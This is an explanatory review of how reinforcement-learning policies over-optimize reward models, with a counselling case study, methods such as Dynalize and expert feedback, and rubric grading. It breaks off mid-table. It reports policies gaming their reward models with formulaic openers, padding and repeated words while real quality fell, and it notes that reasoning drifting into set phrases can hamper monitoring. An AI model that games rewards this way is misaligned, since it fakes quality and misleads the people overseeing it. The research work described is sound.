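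The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that the company had first fine-tuned to write clinically appropriate replies. Its prompts came from a private dataset of 10,000 samples of real conversations, with the patients' identities removed, and it had to write the counsellor's next reply. At each of 200 steps, it wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts, so the reward model scored 102,400 replies in a single run, more than three times the number of samples it had been trained on.

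Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a reward model chooses among many replies. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested other reward models on replies from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured form of talking therapy. The right answer was the counsellor's reply from an existing case, and the wrong ones came from language models prompted to make subtle mistakes, such as not listening to the client. The best reward model chose the right reply in 86% of pairs, but ranked it above four wrong replies only 67% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, used as an LLM judge, did worse on pairs (78%) but better against four wrong replies (73%), so the reward model that does better on pairs can do worse when there are more replies to choose from.

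Three licensed CBT practitioners each checked 200 of these pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of cases. But one reply in each pair had a planted fault, and replies from the same policy usually differ in less obvious ways.

### MindEval

Baldo and colleagues needed a measure other than the reward to find out whether the replies were really improving, so they used *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Sword Health had released a year earlier. In *MindEval*, one language model plays a patient with a detailed life history while the model under test plays the counsellor. A third model grades the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Clinical psychologists with doctorates helped write the criteria and the prompts. In the original tests, the best of 12 general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 3.83.

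Baldo and colleagues tested each saved version of the policy on 50 patient profiles in ten-turn conversations. To save money, they used Z.ai's model GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge. Because the judge was different, their scores are not comparable with the original ones.

### Higher rewards and worse counselling

The reward score kept rising during the run, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. Gao and colleagues' scaling laws describe the same rise and fall. The training used clipping and a KL penalty, but neither prevented the decline. The scores for the five criteria show where the policy got worse.

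| Criterion | Best version | Average, steps 150–200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |
| Mean | 3.69 | 3.39 | −0.30 |

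Half of the decline comes from the last criterion, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulas. The policy mostly became formulaic, though it also lost some clinical skill.

The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer, asked several questions at once, and often ended by offering the patient a choice between two options. Baldo and colleagues checked the final policy's replies for 20 faults that their remedy had identified in a separate run. More than 90% of the replies had at least one, and the average reply had over four, almost three times as many as at the start of training.

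The appendix gives examples that the team picked. One patient said that irritation at someone's habits "kinda took over". The policy answered in about 210 words, opening with "Okay", retelling the patient's week, suggesting three techniques and asking two questions. Another patient mentioned going for ice cream after their wife's dental appointment. The policy asked what the wife had been like on the couple's first date, although the patient had not mentioned that date.

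A reward model like this could result even if psychologists labelled every pair correctly. One "Okay" does no harm, so a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark either down for it. It becomes irritating when a patient reads it for the sixth time, but a label on a single reply cannot record that. If good replies in the training data opened with "Okay" slightly more often, the reward model could have learned to favour it, as Hahm and colleagues' reward model learned to favour the word "AI". Baldo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

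### Readers' votes instead of experts' labels

The team ran the same experiment on short stories, with a reward model based on ordinary readers' preferences. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. They kept a pair only if the votes differed by at least 25% and the preferred story was newer, so that its lead didn't come from having more time to collect votes. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often, which left 43,827 pairs for training.

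Their reward model agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs, about the same accuracy as Sword Health's. It was less reliable on stories written by AI. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues had the reward model pick the best and worst of 64 stories by OpenAI models. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, a small margin given that the two were its top and bottom picks out of 64.

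Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on this reward model. The policy's score on the creative writing benchmark EQ-Bench peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8, again while the reward kept rising. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

The policy's stories also grew to well over 2,000 words, even though Fein and colleagues had balanced the lengths in their data. A typical story in the training data had about 550 words, and anything above 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, had been excluded. The reward model was therefore scoring stories longer than any it had been trained on, and the balancing did not help at those lengths.

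The habits spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its story, even though the reward model does not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The team reports this figure only for stories. Developers read a model's reasoning to monitor it, and they may learn less from reasoning that drifts into set phrases.

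The sizes of the declines aren't comparable because the two tasks differ too much, but the same kind of failure occurred with psychologists' labels as with Reddit votes.

### How Dynalize works

The team's remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties for bad habits as they appear. It works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 replies from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward scores, a note of whether each score was above its group's average, and the current list of penalties.
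2. GLM 5.2 looks for a fault that the higher-scoring replies share and the lower-scoring ones do not. It describes the fault precisely enough for another model to check it on a single reply, and has to find it in replies to at least two prompts.
3. A language model compares the new penalty with the existing ones and discards it if they already cover it. At most one penalty joins the list each time.
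4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new reply against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the replies sampled at a step triggers it.

The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training does not have to wait for it. The reward at step *t* is

$$R_t=r-\lambda\,n_t$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *n*ₜ is the number of penalties on the current list that the reply triggers, and λ is the number of points each one deducts. The team set λ to 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 points means that 62% of psychologists would prefer the higher-scoring reply, so one penalty outweighs any weaker preference.

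One patient in the appendix says that all they can do about stress is pray. The policy trained without penalties opens with "Okay, I hear you", paraphrases the patient's worries at length, and ends by asking whether to change the subject or keep going. As an example with invented scores, suppose the judge flags the filler, the paraphrase and the choice of options, and the group contains three other replies.

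| Reply | Reward model's score | Penalties | Training reward | Advantage without Dynalize | Advantage with Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, I hear you..." | 1.6 | 3 | 0.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Without Dynalize, the update would mainly reinforce the first reply. Dynalize changes the update so that it makes that reply less likely and reinforces B, which has none of the listed faults and to which the reward model gave the second-highest score.

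A penalty has no effect if every reply in a group has the same fault, because it lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. When 60% of replies open with "Okay", a group of 16 will nearly always include some that do not. At 95%, every reply would have the habit in about 44% of groups, assuming the replies are independent. GLM 5.2 therefore has to detect a habit before it becomes nearly universal, as "galactic" did.

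### What the penalties achieved

With Dynalize, the counselling policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, compared with 3.37 for training on the reward model alone. The story-writing policy finished at 60.5 instead of 54.8.

The penalties reduced the counselling policy's reward very little. Late in training, its average score from the reward model was 0.92, compared with 1.00 without penalties. That 0.08 gap corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52% to 48%, whereas the two policies' MindEval scores differed by 0.45 points.

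A developer could also avoid the decline by stopping training early. The policy trained without penalties peaked at 3.69. Dynalize's final score is only 0.11 higher, and its average over steps 150 to 200 is 0.15 higher, with nearly half of the 0.15 coming from the criterion for AI-specific communication. But stopping at the right moment requires a trustworthy outside measure of quality, which Dynalize can run without.

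Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with training on the reward model alone. A simple length penalty, like the ones Reflection and Amazon used, would have been a useful second comparison, because 14 of the 20 counselling penalties mention added length or padding. Dynalize also takes more compute, since a judge has to read every reply.

It reacts only to habits that have already appeared. "Okay" spread as quickly as before until step 47, when a penalty for openers such as "Okay, so" was added to the list. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates to the end. The Dynalize policy's answer to the irritated patient is only about 30 words long, a clear improvement, but it opens with "Got it" and asks two questions.

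The team also tested whether longer conversations would solve the problem without penalties. In the main run, the reward model was given only one of the policy's replies at a time, so its scores could not account for repetition across replies. In the new run, the policy replied up to four times, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient, and the reward was the mean score of its replies. The reward model could now have given a lower score to a fourth "Okay" in a row. But MindEval scores again rose and then fell when the policy trained without penalties, and stayed high with Dynalize. Some of the penalties were the same as in the main run, including those for stacked questions and questions that offer two answers.

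In these longer runs, each fault counted once per conversation, however many replies contained it. Stacking questions in all four replies lowered the score by 0.5 points, the same as stacking them in one, so training rewarded the policy for dropping a habit completely but not for using it less often.

### Retraining the reward model on the discovered faults

Dynalize produces a list of faults and replies that contain them, which a developer could use to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this with replies from the counselling run. They paired replies to the same prompt so that the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 samples to train a new reward model. When they trained a policy on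 it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They conclude that a policy will probably find new ways to exploit a reward model even after developers have corrected its known biases.

Psychologists did not label the 15,000 pairs, so this does not show that new expert labels would fail. One language model wrote the penalties, another applied them, and the old reward model's scores were used to choose among the replies that passed. If the old reward model also gave higher scores to replies with a habit missing from the list, those replies were more likely to be the preferred ones in the new pairs, which would then have strengthened the habit.

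The new model may also have learned little from many of the pairs, because the old reward model may already have ranked them correctly. If penalties were unrelated to the old reward model's scores, a preferred reply from the top quarter would outscore the rejected one about seven times in eight. The true share is probably lower, because GLM 5.2 had looked for faults in high-scoring replies, but the team does not report it.

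It is also unclear how much the retraining changed the reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.6%, almost the same as before, but accuracy had not revealed the original problem either. It would have been better to check whether the new model gave lower scores to replies with the known faults.

Baldo and colleagues describe the penalties from the new run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but the two lists overlap considerably. Both include "Stacked multi-part questions", long restatements and unnecessary explanations of clinical reasoning. So the retraining may not have removed even the habits it targeted. One new fault, the opposite of the old ones, is curt replies such as "Night." that end a conversation without warmth. The new reward model may have learned to favour short replies, since most of the penalties behind its extra training pairs concerned padding.

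If psychologists had been reading the latest policy's replies, they could have objected to such a reply the first time they saw it. Fresh human labels have helped in other projects. The experiment shows that training once on a list of known faults was not enough.

### Language models as graders

The main result depends on MindEval, which comes from the same company and uses a language model as the judge. In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and graded the conversations, so its grades might have favoured a policy that followed its advice. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations.

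| Judge | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, final | Dynalize, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.06 |

All three graders found the decline and rated the final Dynalize policy above the best version trained without penalties. This makes it unlikely that a bias specific to GLM 5.2 explains the result. The team did not report a similar check for the stories, which only GLM 5.2 graded.

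Length is a more serious concern. The team used an optional version of MindEval's instructions that tells the judge to lower all five scores if more than 10% of the counsellor's turns are longer than four sentences. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, this rule lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 3.83 to 3.21. Since the policy trained without penalties wrote longer replies, the rule may explain part of its decline and part of Dynalize's lead.

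Still, some psychologists do object to long replies and menus of options. One who annotated conversations for MindEval complained of having to reread the models' long turns several times. Another objected when a model gave a severely depressed patient four options, because so many choices can overwhelm someone in that state. These comments were about general models, but they suggest that the penalties for padding and menus of options target real faults.

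Pombal and colleagues also compared their original judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with four psychologists on 60 conversations. When two models had counselled the same patient, the judge and a psychologist ranked them in the same order 66% of the time on average, compared with 61% for two psychologists. The judge therefore predicted a psychologist's ranking about as well as another psychologist did, but neither predicted it very well. On AI-specific communication, the criterion whose score fell most in the training run, the psychologists agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Averaging over 50 conversations and several versions of the policy removes much of the random error in the judge's scores, but not any consistent bias. Pombal and colleagues did not check GLM 5.2 as a judge.

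MindEval leaves out patients at immediate risk of harming themselves, and the psychologists found its simulated patients too willing to open up and accept suggestions. The benchmark also cannot measure whether real patients get better.

The penalties may also conflict with what psychologists want. One penalizes replies that introduce an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark", on the grounds that this sounds less confident. Some psychologists would call that good practice because it leaves the patient free to disagree. If the reward model favoured such phrases because psychologists prefer them, Dynalize replaced the experts' judgment with GLM 5.2's. The team reports no expert review of the penalties.

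It also reports no expert ratings of the final policies in the main text or the appendix. The company has collected such ratings before. In May 2026, Sword Health (2026) said that licensed psychologists had judged hundreds of real users' conversations with one of its models and with a leading general-purpose system, and had preferred its model 67% more often, or about 63% of the time if there were no ties. Stanford researchers also asked licensed clinicians to rate conversations with a counselling model the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, without telling the clinicians which model had produced each conversation.

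A similar test of Dynalize would take much less work than collecting 30,000 samples. Three psychologists could each read 50 pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair from each final policy. This would take them about 50 hours in total if each conversation takes ten minutes to read. With only 50 pairs, they could miss a slight preference but would probably detect one as strong as 70% to 30%.

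## Updating the reward model with new expert feedback

A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's responses, but then has to score responses from a policy that has changed during training. One remedy is to collect new expert feedback on the current policy's responses as training proceeds. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries, and Bai and colleagues did it for chat assistants. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. Sword Health's failed retraining did not test this remedy, because language models rather than experts had sorted the new pairs.

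In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) asked how few expert judgments developers need if they collect them during training and the expert writes a full assessment of each response. They used a stronger language model in place of a human expert, which made it affordable to collect tens of thousands of judgments and compare many methods.

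### A stronger model in the expert's place

Researchers call this design sandwiching. The policy and its reward model start out as the same small model, and a much stronger model supplies the feedback and the final grades. The gap in ability between the small model and the stronger one simulates the gap between a model in training and an expert.

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, read a proposal for an AI safety project and planned the best first experiment, one that a researcher could finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for safety researchers, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both settings, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then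 gave a score from 0 to 100. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert model's scores for every response. This took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every cheaper method by the share of this performance gap that it recovered:

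$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{S-S_0}{S_{\max}-S_0}$$

Here *S*₀ is the average score before training, *S*ₘₐₓ is the average after direct training, and *S* is the average that the cheaper method reached. A method that raised the story score by 13.7 points would recover 35% of the gap. The researchers chose by hand when to stop direct training, because the policy's responses became too alike with further training, so full recovery doesn't mean the best possible stories.

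The cheaper methods follow a loop:

1. Train the policy against the reward model for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert score about 100 new responses, and go back to step 1 unless the average has clearly fallen.
3. If it has fallen, collect written assessments of the policy's current responses.
4. Update the reward model with them and continue training.

Ye and Benton followed this loop when they updated the reward model through its prompt. They updated the fine-tuned reward models every few hundred steps, without waiting for the expert's score to fall, because those models were more robust.

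### Prompting or fine-tuning the reward model

The simplest reward model was the small model itself, given the same grading instructions as the expert but no feedback. Training against it recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's score began to fall.

For the first kind of update, the expert model read ten responses along with its own assessments and the small model's, then wrote a rubric meant to bring the two models' assessments closer together. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics this way for stories, used 800 expert-scored stories to test how closely the scores under each rubric followed the expert's, and averaged the scores from the best three. These runs therefore used most of the expert judgments to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimization, and very few to write the rubrics.

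Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, nearly all of it in the first round. In later rounds, the reward model gave almost every story a score near the maximum, even with a new rubric. For plans, the rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, no better than the instructions without feedback.

Putting complete assessments into the prompt as examples worked even less well, because the policy over-optimized against these reward models sooner. The exception was a version with separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% with 5,000 expert judgments but did not help with plans. Picking responses for feedback at random worked as well as picking those on which the reward model was least consistent or furthest from the expert's judgment.

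For the second kind of update, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including both the critique and the score.

| Reward model | Gap recovered, stories | Expert judgments, compared with direct training | Gap recovered, plans | Expert judgments, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
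| Fine-tuned, small batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, large batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | |

The smallest batches for stories were 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 at each update, for a total of 7,500 after three updates. The largest were 20,000 and 10,000, for a total of 50,000. The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning on a few assessments made the small model worse at following the expert than it had been with instructions alone. A developer who can collect only a few hundred assessments would probably do better with a rubric.

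Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in random seed could over-optimize at quite different points. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, at least for stories. The difference between 80% and 100% is less certain, partly because the runs with smaller batches became unstable in later rounds and the researchers did not adjust the training settings to prevent this.

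### Scores alone and written assessments

Ye and Benton trained a scalar reward model to predict the expert's scores for stories without using the written assessments, on as many judgments as in the largest fine-tuning runs. After every update, the policy over-optimized against this model within 200 steps. Each update restored the model's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement soon fell again. They updated the reward model trained on full assessments only every 800 steps, and training against it recovered the whole gap.

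One reason may be that a score contains little information. If the true quality of stories varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score with 4.5 points of noise would supply about 1.3 bits. A critique can identify the sentence that fails and explain why. A model trained only on scores can also learn to reward features that merely accompany good stories, much as Hahm and colleagues' reward model learned to favour the word "AI". Training a model to reproduce the critique corrects it when it gives the right score for the wrong reason.

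However, the reward model trained on assessments also writes an assessment before it scores a new story, while the scalar model produces a score directly. Some of the difference between them could come from this extra reasoning rather than from the expert's words. Ye and Benton did not train a model that learns only from scores and reasons before scoring.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, came closer to separating the two, and used comments from people. They trained two generative reward models that each wrote a critique before choosing between two responses. One was rewarded for every correct choice. The other earned a bonus if its critique also made the same main points as the human annotators' comments in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. The bonus addressed the problem of flawed critiques accompanying correct choices, which occurred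 in 26% of even Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices.

The team then trained a policy with each reward model. Language model judges preferred responses from the policy whose reward model had learned from the comments in 52% of comparisons and responses from the other policy in 39%, and the rest were ties. The preferred responses were also shorter, so a bias toward longer responses does not explain the result. *RRC* had left open whether the HelpSteer3 annotators' reasons were useful, and this is fairly good evidence that they are.

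Ye and Benton also found that they didn't need the expert's scores when they had the written feedback. In one version, they gave the small model the expert's critique without the score and had it use the critique to write its own assessment and score. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the same assessment without seeing the critique. This closed about 80% of the gap for stories, as much as training on the same amount of data with full assessments. Experts who find it hard to choose an exact score could therefore leave it out.

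### Labels on what the policy writes now

Ye and Benton tested whether the updates themselves mattered by training a new policy from the beginning with the reward model from each round of the story experiments. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not. The later reward models agreed with the expert about as well as the first one on stories from early in training, but better on stories from after several hundred steps.

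The later reward models had also learned from more assessments in total, which could account for part of the improvement. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, separated the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. They repeated the procedure four times with very small models, using a larger reward model as the labeller. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above its starting level, even when the reward model learned only from the newest labels and so had no more data than in the first round.

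Combining the labels from all rounds worked better still. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original policy each round, because a policy that had already over-optimized often failed to recover under a better reward model. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization hard to reverse, so their loop checks for it often.

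Frequent updates can reduce the number of labels needed, even without written feedback. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a simulated labeller choose between two responses to each prompt, and adjusted both the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 prompts. They also used the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to help select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. They expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation far beyond their data.

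This tenfold saving is not directly comparable with Ye and Benton's figures, because Asghari and colleagues measured it against a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset, whereas Ye and Benton measured theirs against asking the expert about every response. The two results still suggest that the timing of the labels matters as well as their content.

### Predicting whether a reward model will hold up

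Finding out how a reward model performs in reinforcement learning takes a full training run. Ye and Benton therefore derived a measure that needs only a sample of responses with scores from both the reward model (the proxy) and the expert. They assumed that a small training step changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)$$

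where η is the size of the step. To get the change in the expert's average score, multiply each change in probability by the expert's score for that response and add up the results:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{expert}}\big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{proxy}}\,A_{\text{expert}}\big]$$

The expert's score *R* can give way to the expert's advantage because the proxy's advantages for each prompt average zero, so subtracting a constant from the expert's scores changes nothing. The expert's score should rise if the two advantages tend to have the same sign. Dividing by both standard deviations and averaging over prompts gives the advantage correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

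$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}]}{\sigma(A_{\text{expert}})\,\sigma(A_{\text{proxy}})}\right]$$

Here is an invented example with four stories on the same topic.

| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Proxy's score | Proxy's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +15 | 7 | +1 | +15 |
| B | 60 | +5 | 8 | +2 | +10 |
| C | 50 | −5 | 5 | −1 | +5 |
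| D | 40 | −15 | 4 | −2 | +30 |

The products average 15 and the standard deviations are 11.2 and 1.58, so the correlation is 0.85. Suppose the reward model overrates surprise endings and the policy learns to add one to story D. If that raises the reward model's score for D from 4 to 10 and leaves the expert's at 40, the correlation drops to −0.37, and a training step should make the stories worse.

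The measure compares stories only within a topic, because GRPO does the same. Raw scores from many topics could correlate well just because both graders give higher scores to the same topics. A reliable estimate takes around 1,000 expert-scored responses.

Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to a higher final expert score. But prompts with example assessments could have a high correlation and still fail sooner than rubrics did. In later rubric rounds, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's score was falling. The correlation on early stories also did not predict that the first round's reward model would do worse than later ones.

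When Ye and Benton used the formula to predict how the expert's score would change at each step of a training run, it predicted a rise at almost every step, including those where the score fell. They suggest that problems such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can make the score collapse suddenly. The formula describes one small step from the current policy, and a fault that appears in 1% of responses hardly affects the average until training makes it more common. The correlation is therefore useful for choosing between similar reward models, but developers still have to keep checking the policy with new expert scores.

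### Reward variance and benchmark accuracy

Dividing by the standard deviations also removes any information about how far apart the proxy's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this spacing affects how fast the policy learns. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses the policy is likely to write to a prompt. If the scores are close together, every advantage is close to zero and the policy learns slowly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Moving the scores ten times closer together divides the variance by 100 and makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

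A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still teach very slowly. Razin and colleagues built one by compressing the differences in a simulated expert's scores, and compared it with ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of responses. These are four of the seven rewards they tested:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
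|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Simulated expert, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed expert raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The second correlation was negative largely because training was short and the team had deliberately included the compressed expert to demonstrate this effect. With longer training, policies trained with inaccurate reward models stopped improving earlier, and some got worse. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

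The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo a uniform compression of this kind. Low variance may also explain why Ye and Benton's later rubrics achieved so little. When nearly every story scores close to the maximum, the reward model provides little signal for training the policy to favor one story over another.

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the responses the models picked from sets of 16. The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Among the 17 reward models used to train a policy with PPO, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models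 barely improved the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Picking the best of several responses uses only the ranking, so accuracy matters most. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards and on responses that no benchmark contains.

Reward model benchmarks can better predict the results of policy training when they are closer to the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in results among policies trained with 17 reward models, while a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%.

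Checking a reward model's reasons may also help. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two generative reward models whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The policy kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other, although the reward rose in both. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reward model used in the run that collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other model.

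Across all the reward models they used for training, Lai and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's results. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reasons for it were also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it covers only a handful of reward models, whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between about 73% and 76%, and accuracy can't predict much when it hardly varies. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether a reward model's reasons matched them. Still, the results fit Ye and Benton's finding that learning from reasons makes a reward model harder to exploit. They also make it less surprising that Sword Health's reward model failed in training despite an accuracy of 78.5%.

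### With people as the experts

The fine-tuning run for stories that needed the fewest assessments used 7,500. If people did this work and took 15 minutes to read each 1,000-word story and write a critique, it would take 1,875 hours. Each update of 1,500 assessments would occupy ten writers for about a week, during which the developer must either stop training or continue with an outdated reward model. Asghari and colleagues' method would be even harder to schedule, because collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean waiting for labels about 300 times. Updates at fixed intervals are easier to plan than updates triggered by a fall in quality, and the fine-tuned reward models worked with fixed intervals.

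Scores from different human experts would also vary more than repeated scores from one language model. AI safety researchers would be the natural judges of Haiku's plans, but Baig and colleagues estimated these researchers' agreement on research proposals at only 77%, even after a discussion stage and a filter for strong confidence. If such disagreement is random, it multiplies the advantage correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability. The reliability of the psychiatrists' ratings was 0.30 at best, so even a perfect reward model would have a measured correlation of about 0.55 with one psychiatrist's ratings. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists would raise that to 0.75.

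Differences in strictness between experts could distort the check for over-optimization. If a lenient writer scores the stories at step 100 and a strict one scores them at step 150, the average score will fall even if the stories are just as good. Developers could avoid this by having the same people compare old and new responses side by side, without knowing which are which.

People's written reasons may also be less useful for training a reward model than Opus's were. Ye and Benton instructed the expert model to write its critique first and base the score on it, so the text probably contains most of what determined the score. A novelist, by contrast, may decide within a page that a story is dull and look for reasons afterwards. The HelpSteer3 annotators' comments were useful even though they were only 10 to 50 words long, but most concerned ordinary chatbot answers, not fiction or therapy.

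The same Opus models that gave the feedback also graded the final policies, and Ye and Benton report no human ratings of the stories or plans. A policy that learned to write responses that Opus rated highly but human readers found annoying would still have counted as a success. The design also assumes that the expert can recognize a good response. If the policy writes plans with errors that researchers regularly miss, each round of new feedback will contain the same mistake.

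Written feedback can help explain why human experts disagree, but the experiments could not measure this advantage because each had only one expert. If two psychiatrists give the same reply a 2 and a 4, a developer can't tell from the scores whether one of them was careless. Their written reasons could show that they apply different standards, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, and the developer could then decide which standard the reward model should learn.

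## Physicians' written criteria as an alternative

A reward model has to infer the experts' standards from examples. Experts can also write their standards down and have a language model check each response against them. A large public example in medicine is HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health.

### How HealthBench scores a response

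OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on a medical benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion describes something a response should contain or avoid and is worth between −10 and +10 points. One example in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) rewards advice to see a health professional for a proper evaluation, and another penalizes listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

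The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the number of points earned divided by the largest number available:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Negative criteria count only in the numerator, so a bad response can score below zero.

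*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) includes a complete rubric of this kind, which a language model wrote from a reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose response A calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it, while response B says only to give about 150 and explains why.

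| Criterion, shortened | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | +5 | met | |
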